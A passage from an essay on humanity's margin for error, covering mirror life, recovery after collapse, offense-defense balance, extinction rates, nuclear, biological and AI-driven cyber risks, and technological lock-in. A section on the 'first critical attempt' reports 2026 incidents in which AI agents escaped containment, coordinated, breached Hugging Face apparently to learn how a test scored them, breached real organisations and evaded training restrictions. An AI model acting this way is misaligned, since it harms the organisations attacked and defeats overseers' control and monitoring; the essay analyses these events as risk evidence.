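None of these steps is a binding international ban. But there is little opposition to stopping short of a living mirror cell, and the scientists who gave the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make one. The disagreement is about how much earlier to stop. Mirror-image molecules could make long-lasting drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly and the immune system tends to ignore them. However, research on them also produces some of what a person would need to build a whole mirror cell. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that mirror genomes, complete sets of mirror proteins and other enabling technologies "could be key precursors". *Mirror Life* (2025) describes an argument in *Nature* about where to set the limit, including an article in which the chemist Ting Zhu asked whether research on mirror-image molecular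 biology should stop at all.

If five stages of research towards mirror bacteria remained and each took two years, someone who broke a ban on only the last stage would need two years to finish. Breaking a ban on the last three stages would take six years, which would give others more time to notice. But the broader ban would also stop scientists who only want to make medicines. They might refuse to support it, and without their support it would be much harder to enforce. This is why Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders not to make mirror bacteria, and says that rules on the enabling technologies need more discussion.

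A living mirror cell is a good candidate for a ban under Sandberg's conditions, because few people want one and building it would, for now, take an expensive project in a well-equipped laboratory. The enabling technologies are a worse candidate, because companies want them and many laboratories can work on them. The cell may also become harder to ban, because biologists are learning to build ordinary cells from scratch. Progress there would make a mirror cell cheaper even if everyone working on mirror molecules stopped. The Straits Times article proposes that companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, which would create a checkpoint that many projects would have to pass.

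The case of mirror life is encouraging because the scientists best able to make it raised the alarm themselves, a decade or more before it was possible. People commonly understand a technology's dangers only once it has become hard to control, a problem Sandberg mentions called the Collingridge dilemma. But the scientists who raised the alarm were asking their colleagues to give up something that had never earned anybody money, so we can't infer much from this case about whether a profitable industry would do the same.

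### Hoyle's argument that there is only one attempt

If a dangerous technology destroyed civilisation, the survivors might not be able to rebuild it. The astronomer Fred Hoyle argued in *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964) that developing advanced technology from primitive conditions requires coal, oil and rich metal ores close to the surface. He thought the first civilisation to do this would use them up, so later civilisations could not repeat it. He called this process "a one-shot affair", and thought the same was true of every planet with intelligent life.

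Hoyle's argument is strongest for oil. In 1859 Edwin Drake struck oil in Pennsylvania at a depth of about 21 metres, with a simple drill in a wooden derrick. Companies now extract most oil from far deeper, often from under the sea or from rock that they have to fracture first. A society starting over with hand tools would probably find very little oil.

The argument is much weaker for coal. Britain mined a little over 2 billion tonnes between 1700 and 1850, while it industrialised. The world now mines about that much every three months, and known reserves are over a trillion tonnes. Some of these reserves are easy to reach. In recent years one open-pit mine in Wyoming has produced more than 50 million tonnes a year, not far below Britain's entire output in 1850. People with shovels could not dig nearly as fast, but they would need much less coal.

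At the present rate, people would burn the known coal reserves in about 120 years, presumably starting with the most accessible coal. MacAskill suggests in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that this is a reason to leave some in the ground. Switching to clean energy would protect the climate and preserve coal that survivors could use to rebuild industry after a collapse.

Hoyle was thinking partly of other species that might succeed us, but his argument is weaker for them. If another intelligent animal took a hundred million years to evolve, some new coal would have formed in the meantime, and the movement of the Earth's crust would have brought fresh ores towards the surface. Human survivors a few centuries after a collapse are the most likely to lack accessible coal and ores.

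### Scrap, charcoal and other routes

Unlike their ancestors, those survivors would have several centuries' worth of refined metal on the surface. Old electrical wire is almost pure copper, whereas the ore mined today often contains less than 1%. Aluminium would be an even better find, because extracting it from ore takes a great deal of electricity but a simple furnace can melt scrap. Steel rusts, but rust is still more than half iron, so a ruined city would be a rich source of iron long after its buildings had fallen down.

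People rebuilding after a collapse could also smelt iron without coal. *The Knowledge* (2014), Lewis Dartnell's book on how to rebuild civilisation, points out that Brazilian companies still do this on a large scale with charcoal. But making charcoal takes a lot of land. If a hectare of managed woodland yields enough charcoal each year to smelt one tonne of iron, Britain would have needed 2.3 million hectares, or a tenth of the country, to make the roughly 2.3 million tonnes it produced in 1850. Replacing all the coal that Britain burned that year, including what heated homes and drove engines, would have taken about 18 million hectares, almost four-fifths of the country. A charcoal economy could therefore have plenty of tools and machines but would have to use much less energy overall. This would matter less to a small population with a lot of empty land.

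People who already knew what was possible could also skip stages. An electric generator is a coil of wire turning near a magnet, and a water wheel can drive one. Water wheels are about two thousand years old, but Europeans didn't use them to drive generators until the nineteenth century because nobody had known that moving a magnet near a wire could produce a current. A town with scrap copper, a river and a good physics book could have electric light without building a steam engine.

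No past collapse is a close guide to recovery from a worldwide one, but some show that people can regain a lost technology in a different form. Greeks stopped writing after their palaces fell around 1200 BC and had no script for roughly four centuries. When they began writing again, they adapted the Phoenician alphabet, which was much easier to learn than their old script of about ninety syllable signs. They could do this because the Phoenicians had kept writing, but after a worldwide collapse there might be no neighbours who had kept the technology.

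### How many people it takes to keep a skill

Books would help survivors rebuild, but MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument that weapons are hard to rebuild from documents applies equally to hospitals, power stations and anything else of similar complexity. Survivors would also need living experts, and the number of survivors could determine which skills lasted.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a model of this in 2004. In each generation, N learners try to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, which is larger for harder skills. Copies also vary, by an amount β, so an occasional learner surpasses the teacher and becomes the model for the next generation. The average level of skill then changes each generation by

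−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

A larger group is more likely to produce an exceptional learner. Skill grows if the number of learners, N, is above e^(α/β − 0.577) and declines if it is below. Maintaining the skill takes about 83 learners if α is five times β, about 12,000 if it is ten times β, and about 1.8 million if it is fifteen times β.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than ten thousand years ago. Its few thousand people later stopped making bone tools and catching fish. Other researchers doubt that they lost these skills through poor copying, and suggest that the tools were no longer worth the effort of making them. The model also leaves out writing, which can partly preserve a skill through a generation without experts. But it gives a reason to think that a disaster that left a few thousand scattered survivors would set people back much further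 than one that left ten million in contact with each other.

Even a few thousand survivors might eventually recover. Luisa Rodriguez, who in 2020 analysed the aftermath of several disasters, thought that humanity would probably survive one that killed 99.99% of people, leaving about 800,000. Farming arose independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age, so it does not seem to have been a lucky accident, and survivors would start with crops and animals already bred for thousands of years. They might still not rebuild industry, however, and nobody has direct evidence of how likely they would be to do so.

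### How much a second attempt would be worth

Suppose that each attempt at building an advanced civilisation has a chance s of reaching lasting safety. If it fails, there is a chance q that the failure leaves people free to start again, and then a chance r that they climb back to the same point. The chance of ever reaching safety is

P = s/(1 − (1 − s) × q × r)

The table assumes that four failures in five leave people free to start again. The first row is Hoyle's view.

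| Chance of climbing back after a collapse | Each attempt has a 50% chance of safety | Each attempt has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 10% |
| 50% | 63% | 16% |
| 90% | 78% | 28% |
| 100% | 83% | 36% |

If recovery is likely, humanity has a noticeably wider margin for error than Hoyle thought. The benefit is smaller if each attempt uses up fuel that the next one needs. Suppose the chance of recovery is 90% after the first collapse, 50% after the second and zero after that. If each attempt has an even chance of reaching safety, the overall chance of safety is 72% instead of 78%.

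The assumption about q may be too generous. Survivors of a nuclear war could start again, but nobody could after human extinction, and people living under a permanent dictatorship might not be allowed to. Ord attributes more than half of his estimate of existential risk to AI with goals that conflict with ours, and such an AI might not leave anyone able to rebuild. If only one failure in five left people free to start again, the first column would rise only from 50% to 56%, even if those people were certain to recover.

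A restarted civilisation would also face its old dangers again, and some could come sooner. Survivors would inherit tonnes of fissile material among the scrap. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so 97% would remain after a thousand years. The survivors would have lost the skills to design weapons and would need generations to recover the physics, but they would not have to produce the fissile material, which accounted for most of the Manhattan Project's spending. They might therefore have nuclear weapons before they had governments able to control them.

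## Whether the margin for error is shrinking

Survivors who found plutonium in the ruins would have less room for mistakes than the people who first made it, because they could build a bomb far more cheaply. The cost of causing a given harm is one of the few parts of the margin for error that anyone can measure. Nobody can find out how many mistakes a civilisation would survive without making them, so researchers have to look at things that should change along with the margin:

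- The cost of causing a given amount of harm, in money, time and skill.
- The number of people or governments able to cause it.
- The warning time between the first sign of danger and the harm.
- The quality of defence, meaning the share of attacks or accidents that people can stop or recover from.

A weapon may become cheaper to make while the police get better at stopping people from using it, so a fall in cost is not enough to show that the margin for error has shrunk. The margin can also shrink for one danger while growing for another. For example, people might get worse at stopping computer viruses but better at stopping biological ones.

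### When more investment helps the attacker first

New technology often strengthens both attackers and defenders. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask which side gains more when both invest more. Their first example is a border wall. A wall along half the border gives much less than half the protection, because an invader can go round it. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

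Their second example is software. Suppose a program has N flaws. An attacker finds A of them at random, while the defender finds and repairs D. Each flaw the attacker finds has a D/N chance of being one that the defender has already repaired, so the number the attacker can expect to use is

A × (N − D)/N

If the program has 100 flaws and both sides search equally hard, the result is:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can expect to use |
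|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching helps the attacker. Later the defender has found so many that few are left for the attacker to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern wherever a defender can eventually cover every route of attack and a fully covered route is safe. AI tools that find flaws would let both sides search more, which would help attackers for a while and then defenders.

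The last few flaws matter because an attacker may need only one. If each side had found 99 of the 100, the attacker would still have a 99% chance of knowing the one that the defender had missed. The model also assumes that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that defenders' later advantage depends on companies paying for it. A hospital that never updates its software remains exposed to every flaw that attackers find, however good repair tools become.

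Some defences may never catch up with attackers. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. On average, two missiles out of ten will get through, or twenty out of a hundred, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors in the second case. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could fill the sky with interceptors without them getting in each other's way, so they expect the attacker to keep gaining as both sides add missiles.

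*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) leaves attacks with pathogens to later work, but suggests that parts of biology may be more like missile defence than like software. Even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model.

### How dangerous nature is

To tell whether people have made their own situation more dangerous, it helps to know how dangerous it was before. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates this using only the length of time that humans have already survived, rather than a list of risks such as asteroids, volcanoes and diseases, which might leave something out.

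With a constant natural hazard rate μ, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt), so a high rate would make a long record of survival very unlikely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues look for the rate at which the record would be only a tenth as likely as it would be with almost no risk:

μ = ln(10)/t ≈ 2.3/t

"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" uses the length of time humans have survived to limit the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, which gives a limit of 1 in 87,000 a year. The genus *Homo* has existed for about two million years, which gives 1 in 870,000, but this limit is lower only because it counts the survival of earlier human species as part of our own record. The paper concludes that the true risk is likely to be below these figures. A much stricter test, which rules out only rates that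 would have given *Homo sapiens* less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long, puts the limit at 1 in 14,000.

Other evidence fits these limits. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once every six million years. Some large volcanic eruptions may happen as often as every 17,000 years, but they don't seem to threaten the species. The most severe eruption of the past two million years came about 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

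A risk of 1 in 870,000 a year is about 1 in 8,700 a century, close to Ord's estimate for natural risks. His estimate for all risks over the next century is more than a thousand times higher. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make a similar comparison for 1962. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, Kennedy's odds for the Cuban missile crisis imply that the risk of extinction that year was more than 250 times their lowest limit for natural extinction risk.

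In each comparison, the estimate of natural risk is based on a long record, but the estimate of human-caused risk is a guess. If these guesses are even roughly right, humanity's margin for error became much smaller at some point in the twentieth century, but they don't show whether it is still shrinking.

### Nuclear weapons

By some measures, the margin for error with nuclear weapons has held up fairly well. Building a bomb still takes fissile material, and making that requires an industrial plant that is hard to hide. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them, and South Africa has dismantled the six bombs it built. The world's arsenals have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, though that is still enough for a catastrophe.

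The warning time before an attack shrank early on and has stayed short. Bombers took hours to reach their targets, but a missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and one launched from a nearby submarine can arrive sooner. Leaders may have only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real.

*Too Close for Comfort* (2014) describes 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 that Chatham House, a London research institute, considered close to nuclear use. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov reportedly talked a submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. In 1979 a training program made American warning computers display a massive Soviet attack. In 1995 Russian operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and aides brought President Yeltsin the briefcase he would have used to order a launch.

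How worrying this record is depends on how close each case came to nuclear war. If each of the 13 had an independent 10% chance of ending in war, the chance of getting through them all was about 25%. If each had a 1% chance, it was about 88%. The alarms are evidence for both readings. In 1979, for example, computers gave a false warning, but officers checked the radars and satellites directly and found no missiles.

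The record also can't show whether close calls are becoming rarer. Recent incidents are more likely than old ones to still be classified, so a list of known cases would get shorter towards the present even if close calls were just as common.

### Biology

Making a biological weapon requires no ingredient as scarce as plutonium. Experts quoted in Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发* ("AI makes biological weapons easier to develop") say that the laboratory work takes some skill and tens of thousands of dollars' worth of equipment and materials. Many people could afford this, so the number who could cause harm depends largely on how many have the skill. AI systems might increase that number by explaining the work to beginners.

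AI systems have already mastered much of the theory in biology. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use AI with novices who had only the internet. On biology tasks done at a computer, those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The AI systems often did better alone than when novices used them.

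Laboratory work turned out to be different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on tasks that model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use the leading AI models, with the safety filters switched off, and the others could use only the internet. The core task was to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus of a kind used in gene therapy.

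| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: would complete the core task | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the core task | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew the cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core task. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results for all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore range from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core task, so it doesn't show that AI gave no help. More of the AI group also got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone's hands teaches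 things that text cannot. This fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about tacit knowledge.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI models, weakens that interpretation. The trial had counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right DNA for one of the tasks, and only 12 of them (21%) finished it, which suggested that clumsy laboratory work was the main obstacle. But many had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, so the success rate for the practical part could be as high as 41%. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

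Other evidence also suggests that lack of skill is becoming a weaker barrier. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills. But Hong and colleagues warn against using their laboratory trial as a worst-case estimate, and nobody seems to have repeated it with 2026 models.

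Even a large effect on skill would not raise the danger by the same factor, because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid detection. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical future trial finding that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

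Defence is harder to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also quotes Sella Nevo of RAND as saying that the window for building preventive infrastructure "is open now". The number of people able to do harm is probably growing, but nobody knows how fast, or whether defences are improving faster.

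### Cyberattacks

The clearest recent change is in hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete on their own. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or almost tripling each year. In February 2026, it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which is an almost sixfold increase each year. Two later models substantially exceeded both trends, though AISI could not say whether this was the start of a faster trend.

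In December 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, passed the institute's hardest test by breaking into a simulated company network. The test took five months to design, build and secure, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The institute saw no evidence that progress would slow. Britain's AI minister said people had expected the test to last until the following year, according to Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*.

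The simulated network had no human security team, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But it added that the network might be more secure than many real ones.

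More people are also getting access to strong models sooner. AISI found that recent downloadable models were about as good at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. This gap gives defenders time to prepare before attackers can run a similar model privately and without safeguards.

Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that if both sides use similar tools, they may find the same flaws, which helps the defender. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until it is fixed. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. It admits that none of its recommendations are new, and companies that ignored them before may well continue to do so.

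The margin is probably shrinking for organisations with poor security, though most can still recover from an attack if they have good backups. Hacking would threaten civilisation only if it disabled many essential services at once, or if the attacker was an AI system that nobody could shut down.

### The first critical attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think superintelligent AI will leave almost no margin for error. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers will have to make it safe on the first critical attempt. People can survive the failures of an AI system that is too weak to overpower humanity, study them and try again, but once a system is strong enough, a failure could kill everyone.

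Developers can practise only on weaker systems, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the lessons will carry over. A stronger system would have options that the weaker ones lacked, so its behaviour in tests might not show what it would do with real power. They compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the parts on the ground but can't reach the probe to repair it in space, and probes have failed despite careful testing.

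Others reply that developers can release each model with limited powers, see what goes wrong and fix it before building a slightly stronger one. In a 2022 response to an earlier version of Yudkowsky's argument, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that developers have to succeed at the first critical attempt, but disagreed that they can learn nothing useful from earlier failures. If the last step is small enough, the system that could overpower people may closely resemble one that developers have already tested.

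The risk depends heavily on how reliably repairs made in weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Suppose that developers have fixed 20 faults in weaker systems and that any one of them would be fatal if it returned in a stronger system. If each repair has an independent 95% chance of still working, the chance that all 20 work is 36%. If each has a 99.5% chance, it is 90%. The calculation is probably too pessimistic about these 20 faults, since overlapping safeguards might catch a fault that one repair missed. But it leaves out faults that appear only in the stronger system, which are the ones Yudkowsky and Soares fear most.

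In 2026 AI agents repeatedly reached outside systems without permission. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, and that some of the breaches happened as early as April. Press Trust of India reported that in September another OpenAI agent got past its restrictions during training, and that the company paused other training of its most capable models.

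People who trust gradual deployment can treat these incidents as examples of the correction process working. The breaches were not catastrophic, outsiders investigated the largest one, and the companies published what had happened and stopped some of their work. METR thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test scored them, a much more limited aim than seizing power. Developers can also look for this kind of fault in the next model.

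Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that containment failed again in September, after the July attack had shown everyone the danger. OpenAI also learned of the July attack only after its victim announced it. A more capable system might leave no victim able to report a breach, or might behave well until it no longer had to.

The incidents are strong evidence that developers could not reliably contain or monitor their agents in 2026. They are weaker evidence about the central disagreement, because all the agents involved were weak enough for people to stop them. The companies' response shows that they will sometimes pause after a scare, but a pause helps only if it comes before the critical attempt.

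### Why survival is weak evidence of safety

A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so the absence of one from the record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. People could investigate the 2026 breaches, and historians can count nuclear close calls, only because none of these events killed everyone.

A short record would be weak evidence in any case. The method that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used for natural extinction, when applied to the 81 years from 1945 to 2026, rules out only rates of nuclear extinction above about 1 in 35 a year. Humanity would have had a 44% chance of surviving that long at a risk of 1% a year and a 92% chance at 0.1% a year, so its survival is not surprising at either rate.

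Suppose a thousand planets each invent nuclear weapons, and half of them face a 1% risk of extinction every year while the other half face 0.1%. After 81 years, about 220 of the more dangerous planets and 460 of the safer ones would survive, all with the same record of no extinction. Survivors who began by thinking the two kinds of planet equally common should now put the chance that theirs is a dangerous one at about 32%, down from 50%. Some philosophers would reject even this small reduction, because anyone able to ask the question was bound to find that they had survived. Others reply that survival is still evidence, just as a prisoner who lives through a firing squad has reason to suspect that the soldiers meant to miss.

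Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether this problem undermines their estimate of natural risk. They considered species that usually take a million years to develop science but face so much danger that they typically die out after a thousand. The few that developed science in time would have done so unusually early, so they would look back on a record of only about a thousand years. A 200,000-year record therefore remains good evidence of low natural risk. In the simplest version of their model, correcting for survivorship less than doubles the upper limit on that risk. The correction could be much larger if science always needed nearly 200,000 years to develop, but they think that is implausible.

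This defence does not work for nuclear weapons, because humanity must have survived 81 years of them for anyone to ask the question in 2026, however great the danger was. False alarms and minor accidents are more informative, since people usually live through them whether the overall risk is high or low. A new technology has an even shorter record. By late 2026, four years had passed since the release of ChatGPT, and under the same test, surviving them would rule out only an annual extinction risk from AI above about 44%.

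## Whether the order of inventions has lasting effects

A civilisation has more room for mistakes if vaccines arrive before engineered pathogens. It is less clear whether the order would still matter once people had both. Perhaps every civilisation that survives ends up with much the same technology, whatever came first. Or the first technologies to catch on may influence which ones people develop next, so that a chance event early on still has effects centuries later.

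### Two urns

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, and the urn's contents are fixed. Suppose it holds 50 red balls and 50 white ones, and people eventually draw them all. If the first three are red, each later ball is slightly more likely to be white, and the final collection is half red whatever the order. The order matters a great deal, however, if one of the balls is black and ends the drawing.

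The mathematician George Pólya studied an urn from which someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, then puts it back with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one red ball and one white, the expected final share of red is 50%. A quarter of the time, the first three draws are all red, which leaves four red balls and one white and raises the expected final share of red to 80%. Further draws don't change red's share on average, because the chance of adding another red ball always equals red's current share. White then has only a 1 in 16 chance of ending up with the larger share.

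Early draws matter much more than late ones. If the urn already held 50 balls of each colour, three reds in a row would raise the expected share of red only from 50% to 51.5%.

In Pólya's simplest urn, the shares can settle anywhere. If the leading colour has a more than proportional advantage, one colour can take over completely. For example, if each colour's chance is proportional to the square of its number of balls, the chance of drawing another red after three reds is 94% instead of 80%. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) cites a theorem about urns in which this advantage grows without limit. One colour's share is then certain to approach 100%, but nobody can predict which colour it will be.

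Bostrom's urn better describes what people know how to make, since learning one method doesn't usually prevent them from discovering another. But people often choose a technology that others have already chosen, so Pólya's urn better describes what they use. What people use also affects what they learn to make, because engineers put most of their effort into improving things that people use.

### When users follow the leader

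In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) worked out how chance could decide between two competing technologies. He imagined many users who choose between them one by one, in random order, and keep whatever they choose. Half, the R-users, naturally prefer technology A, and the other half, the S-users, prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because its makers learn from experience.

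| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| To an R-user | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
| To an S-user | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology, while r and s are the benefits that each earlier user adds. R-users begin by choosing A because a_R is greater than b_R. But even they switch to B once its lead is large enough:

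n_B − n_A > (a_R − b_R)/r

Similarly, S-users switch to A once it leads by more than (b_S − a_S)/s. After either group switches, everyone chooses the leading technology, so its lead can only grow.

Suppose that A is worth 10 to the first R-user and B is worth 7, while A is worth 7 to the first S-user and B is worth 8. Each earlier user of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. R-users then switch to B when it is 31 users ahead, and S-users switch to A when it is 11 users ahead. Until then, each choice is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. A has a 31/42 chance of winning, or about 74%, and it takes about 340 choices on average for either technology to win.

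When A and B have equal numbers of users, A is worth 1 more than B to the average person. The market still settles on B about a quarter of the time, even though everyone chooses sensibly. A small subsidy for A could change the result early on, but it would soon be too small. When B is 30 users ahead, an R-user is indifferent between the two, so almost any subsidy would be enough to make them choose A. When B is 130 users ahead, it would take a subsidy of 10, as much as A was worth to its first R-user.

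This result depends on returns that keep rising. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as people use up the best dam sites, so users have a reason to choose whichever technology is behind, and both technologies survive. Both can also survive if engineers eventually run out of improvements. Arthur points out that two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market until the 1920s, because one was more efficient and the other could handle a wider range of cotton.

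The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that real buyers and sellers can look ahead. Their paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* discusses a numerical example from Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). The first user gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B, but B becomes the better technology once it has more than thirty users. If people know this and expect many others to join, they can all choose B from the beginning. A company that owned B could also sell it cheaply to the first users and recover the money from later ones.

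But looking ahead does not always help. Someone who expects everybody else to choose A should choose A too, because being the only user of B would be worth just 4. Both outcomes are therefore stable, and the result depends on what people expect one another to choose. Arthur's 1989 paper also finds that accurate expectations can make lock-in worse. Selling at a loss helps only if the better technology has a rich owner.

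Home video recording shows that an early lead need not be decisive. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Liebowitz and Margolis say that Betamax and its rival, VHS, used very similar technology, although many people remember Betamax as the better machine. The main difference was that VHS had a larger cassette that held more tape. At first Betamax could record for only one hour, too short for a film. In the summer of 1977 the American company RCA introduced a VHS machine that could record for four hours, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax.

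### The QWERTY keyboard

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its type sat on metal bars that swung up to strike the paper from below, and the bars jammed if the typist hit keys in quick succession. The typist couldn't see the jams, and might later find a row of identical letters on the page. According to David, Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys, partly to reduce the jams. The gun maker Remington took over production in 1873 and moved the R to the top row. A salesman could then impress customers by quickly typing "TYPE WRITER" without leaving that row.

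David argues that QWERTY's position was still weak in 1880, when there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States. Rival designs soon avoided the jams altogether. Some used an "Ideal" keyboard, which put the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, where the typist's fingers rest. Those ten letters can spell more than 70% of English words.

Touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, and its inventors taught it on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Typists then had a reason to learn the layout most offices owned, and offices had a reason to buy the layout most typists knew. Manufacturers could rearrange the keys much more easily than typists could learn a new layout, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too.

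In 1932 August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented a keyboard layout they considered much faster than QWERTY. David says US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that retraining typists on Dvorak's layout would pay for itself within ten days of their return to full-time work. The Navy reported a rise in output of about 74%, according to the Library of Congress (2023). David concludes that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system".

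Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY is worse than the Dvorak layout. The Navy's main study, in 1944, compared 14 typists retrained on the Dvorak layout with 18 given extra training on QWERTY. An article on the Independent Institute website says the official report doesn't show whether the experiment had proper controls. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, Dvorak was a Navy officer at the time and apparently helped oversee the research.

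The Navy also measured the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak typists' speed on the first and last days of training, but the QWERTY typists' average speed over the first four days and the last four. If everyone improved by one word a minute each day for twenty days, the first method would show a gain of 19 words a minute and the second a gain of 16.

In 1956 the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government, commissioned a study from Earle Strong. According to the encyclopedia article *Dvorak keyboard layout*, he retrained a group of typists on Dvorak's layout until they regained their old speed, which took 100 hours. He then trained them further alongside a QWERTY group of similar ability. Strong found no advantage in Dvorak's layout, and the government kept QWERTY. Dvorak's supporters accuse Strong of bias. Three ergonomic studies that Liebowitz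 and Margolis cite found Dvorak's layout 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster than QWERTY.

Whether switching is worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the advantage. The next table uses Strong's figure of 100 hours for retraining.

| Speed advantage of Dvorak's layout | Hours of typing needed to recover the cost |
|---|---|
| 74% | 135 |
| 6.2% | 1,600 |
| 5% | 2,000 |
| 2.3% | 4,300 |

Someone who types for two hours every working day would need about four years to make up the time spent retraining on the Dvorak layout if its speed advantage were 5%, and almost nine if it were 2.3%, so many people would reasonably decide not to switch. But a child learning to type has no old habit to replace, and computers have offered Dvorak as a built-in option since the 1980s. If its advantage were as large as the Navy reported, some schools or companies would probably have adopted it by now.

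QWERTY is good evidence that a technical choice can long outlast the original reason for it, but weak evidence that such choices do great harm.

### Three degrees of path dependence

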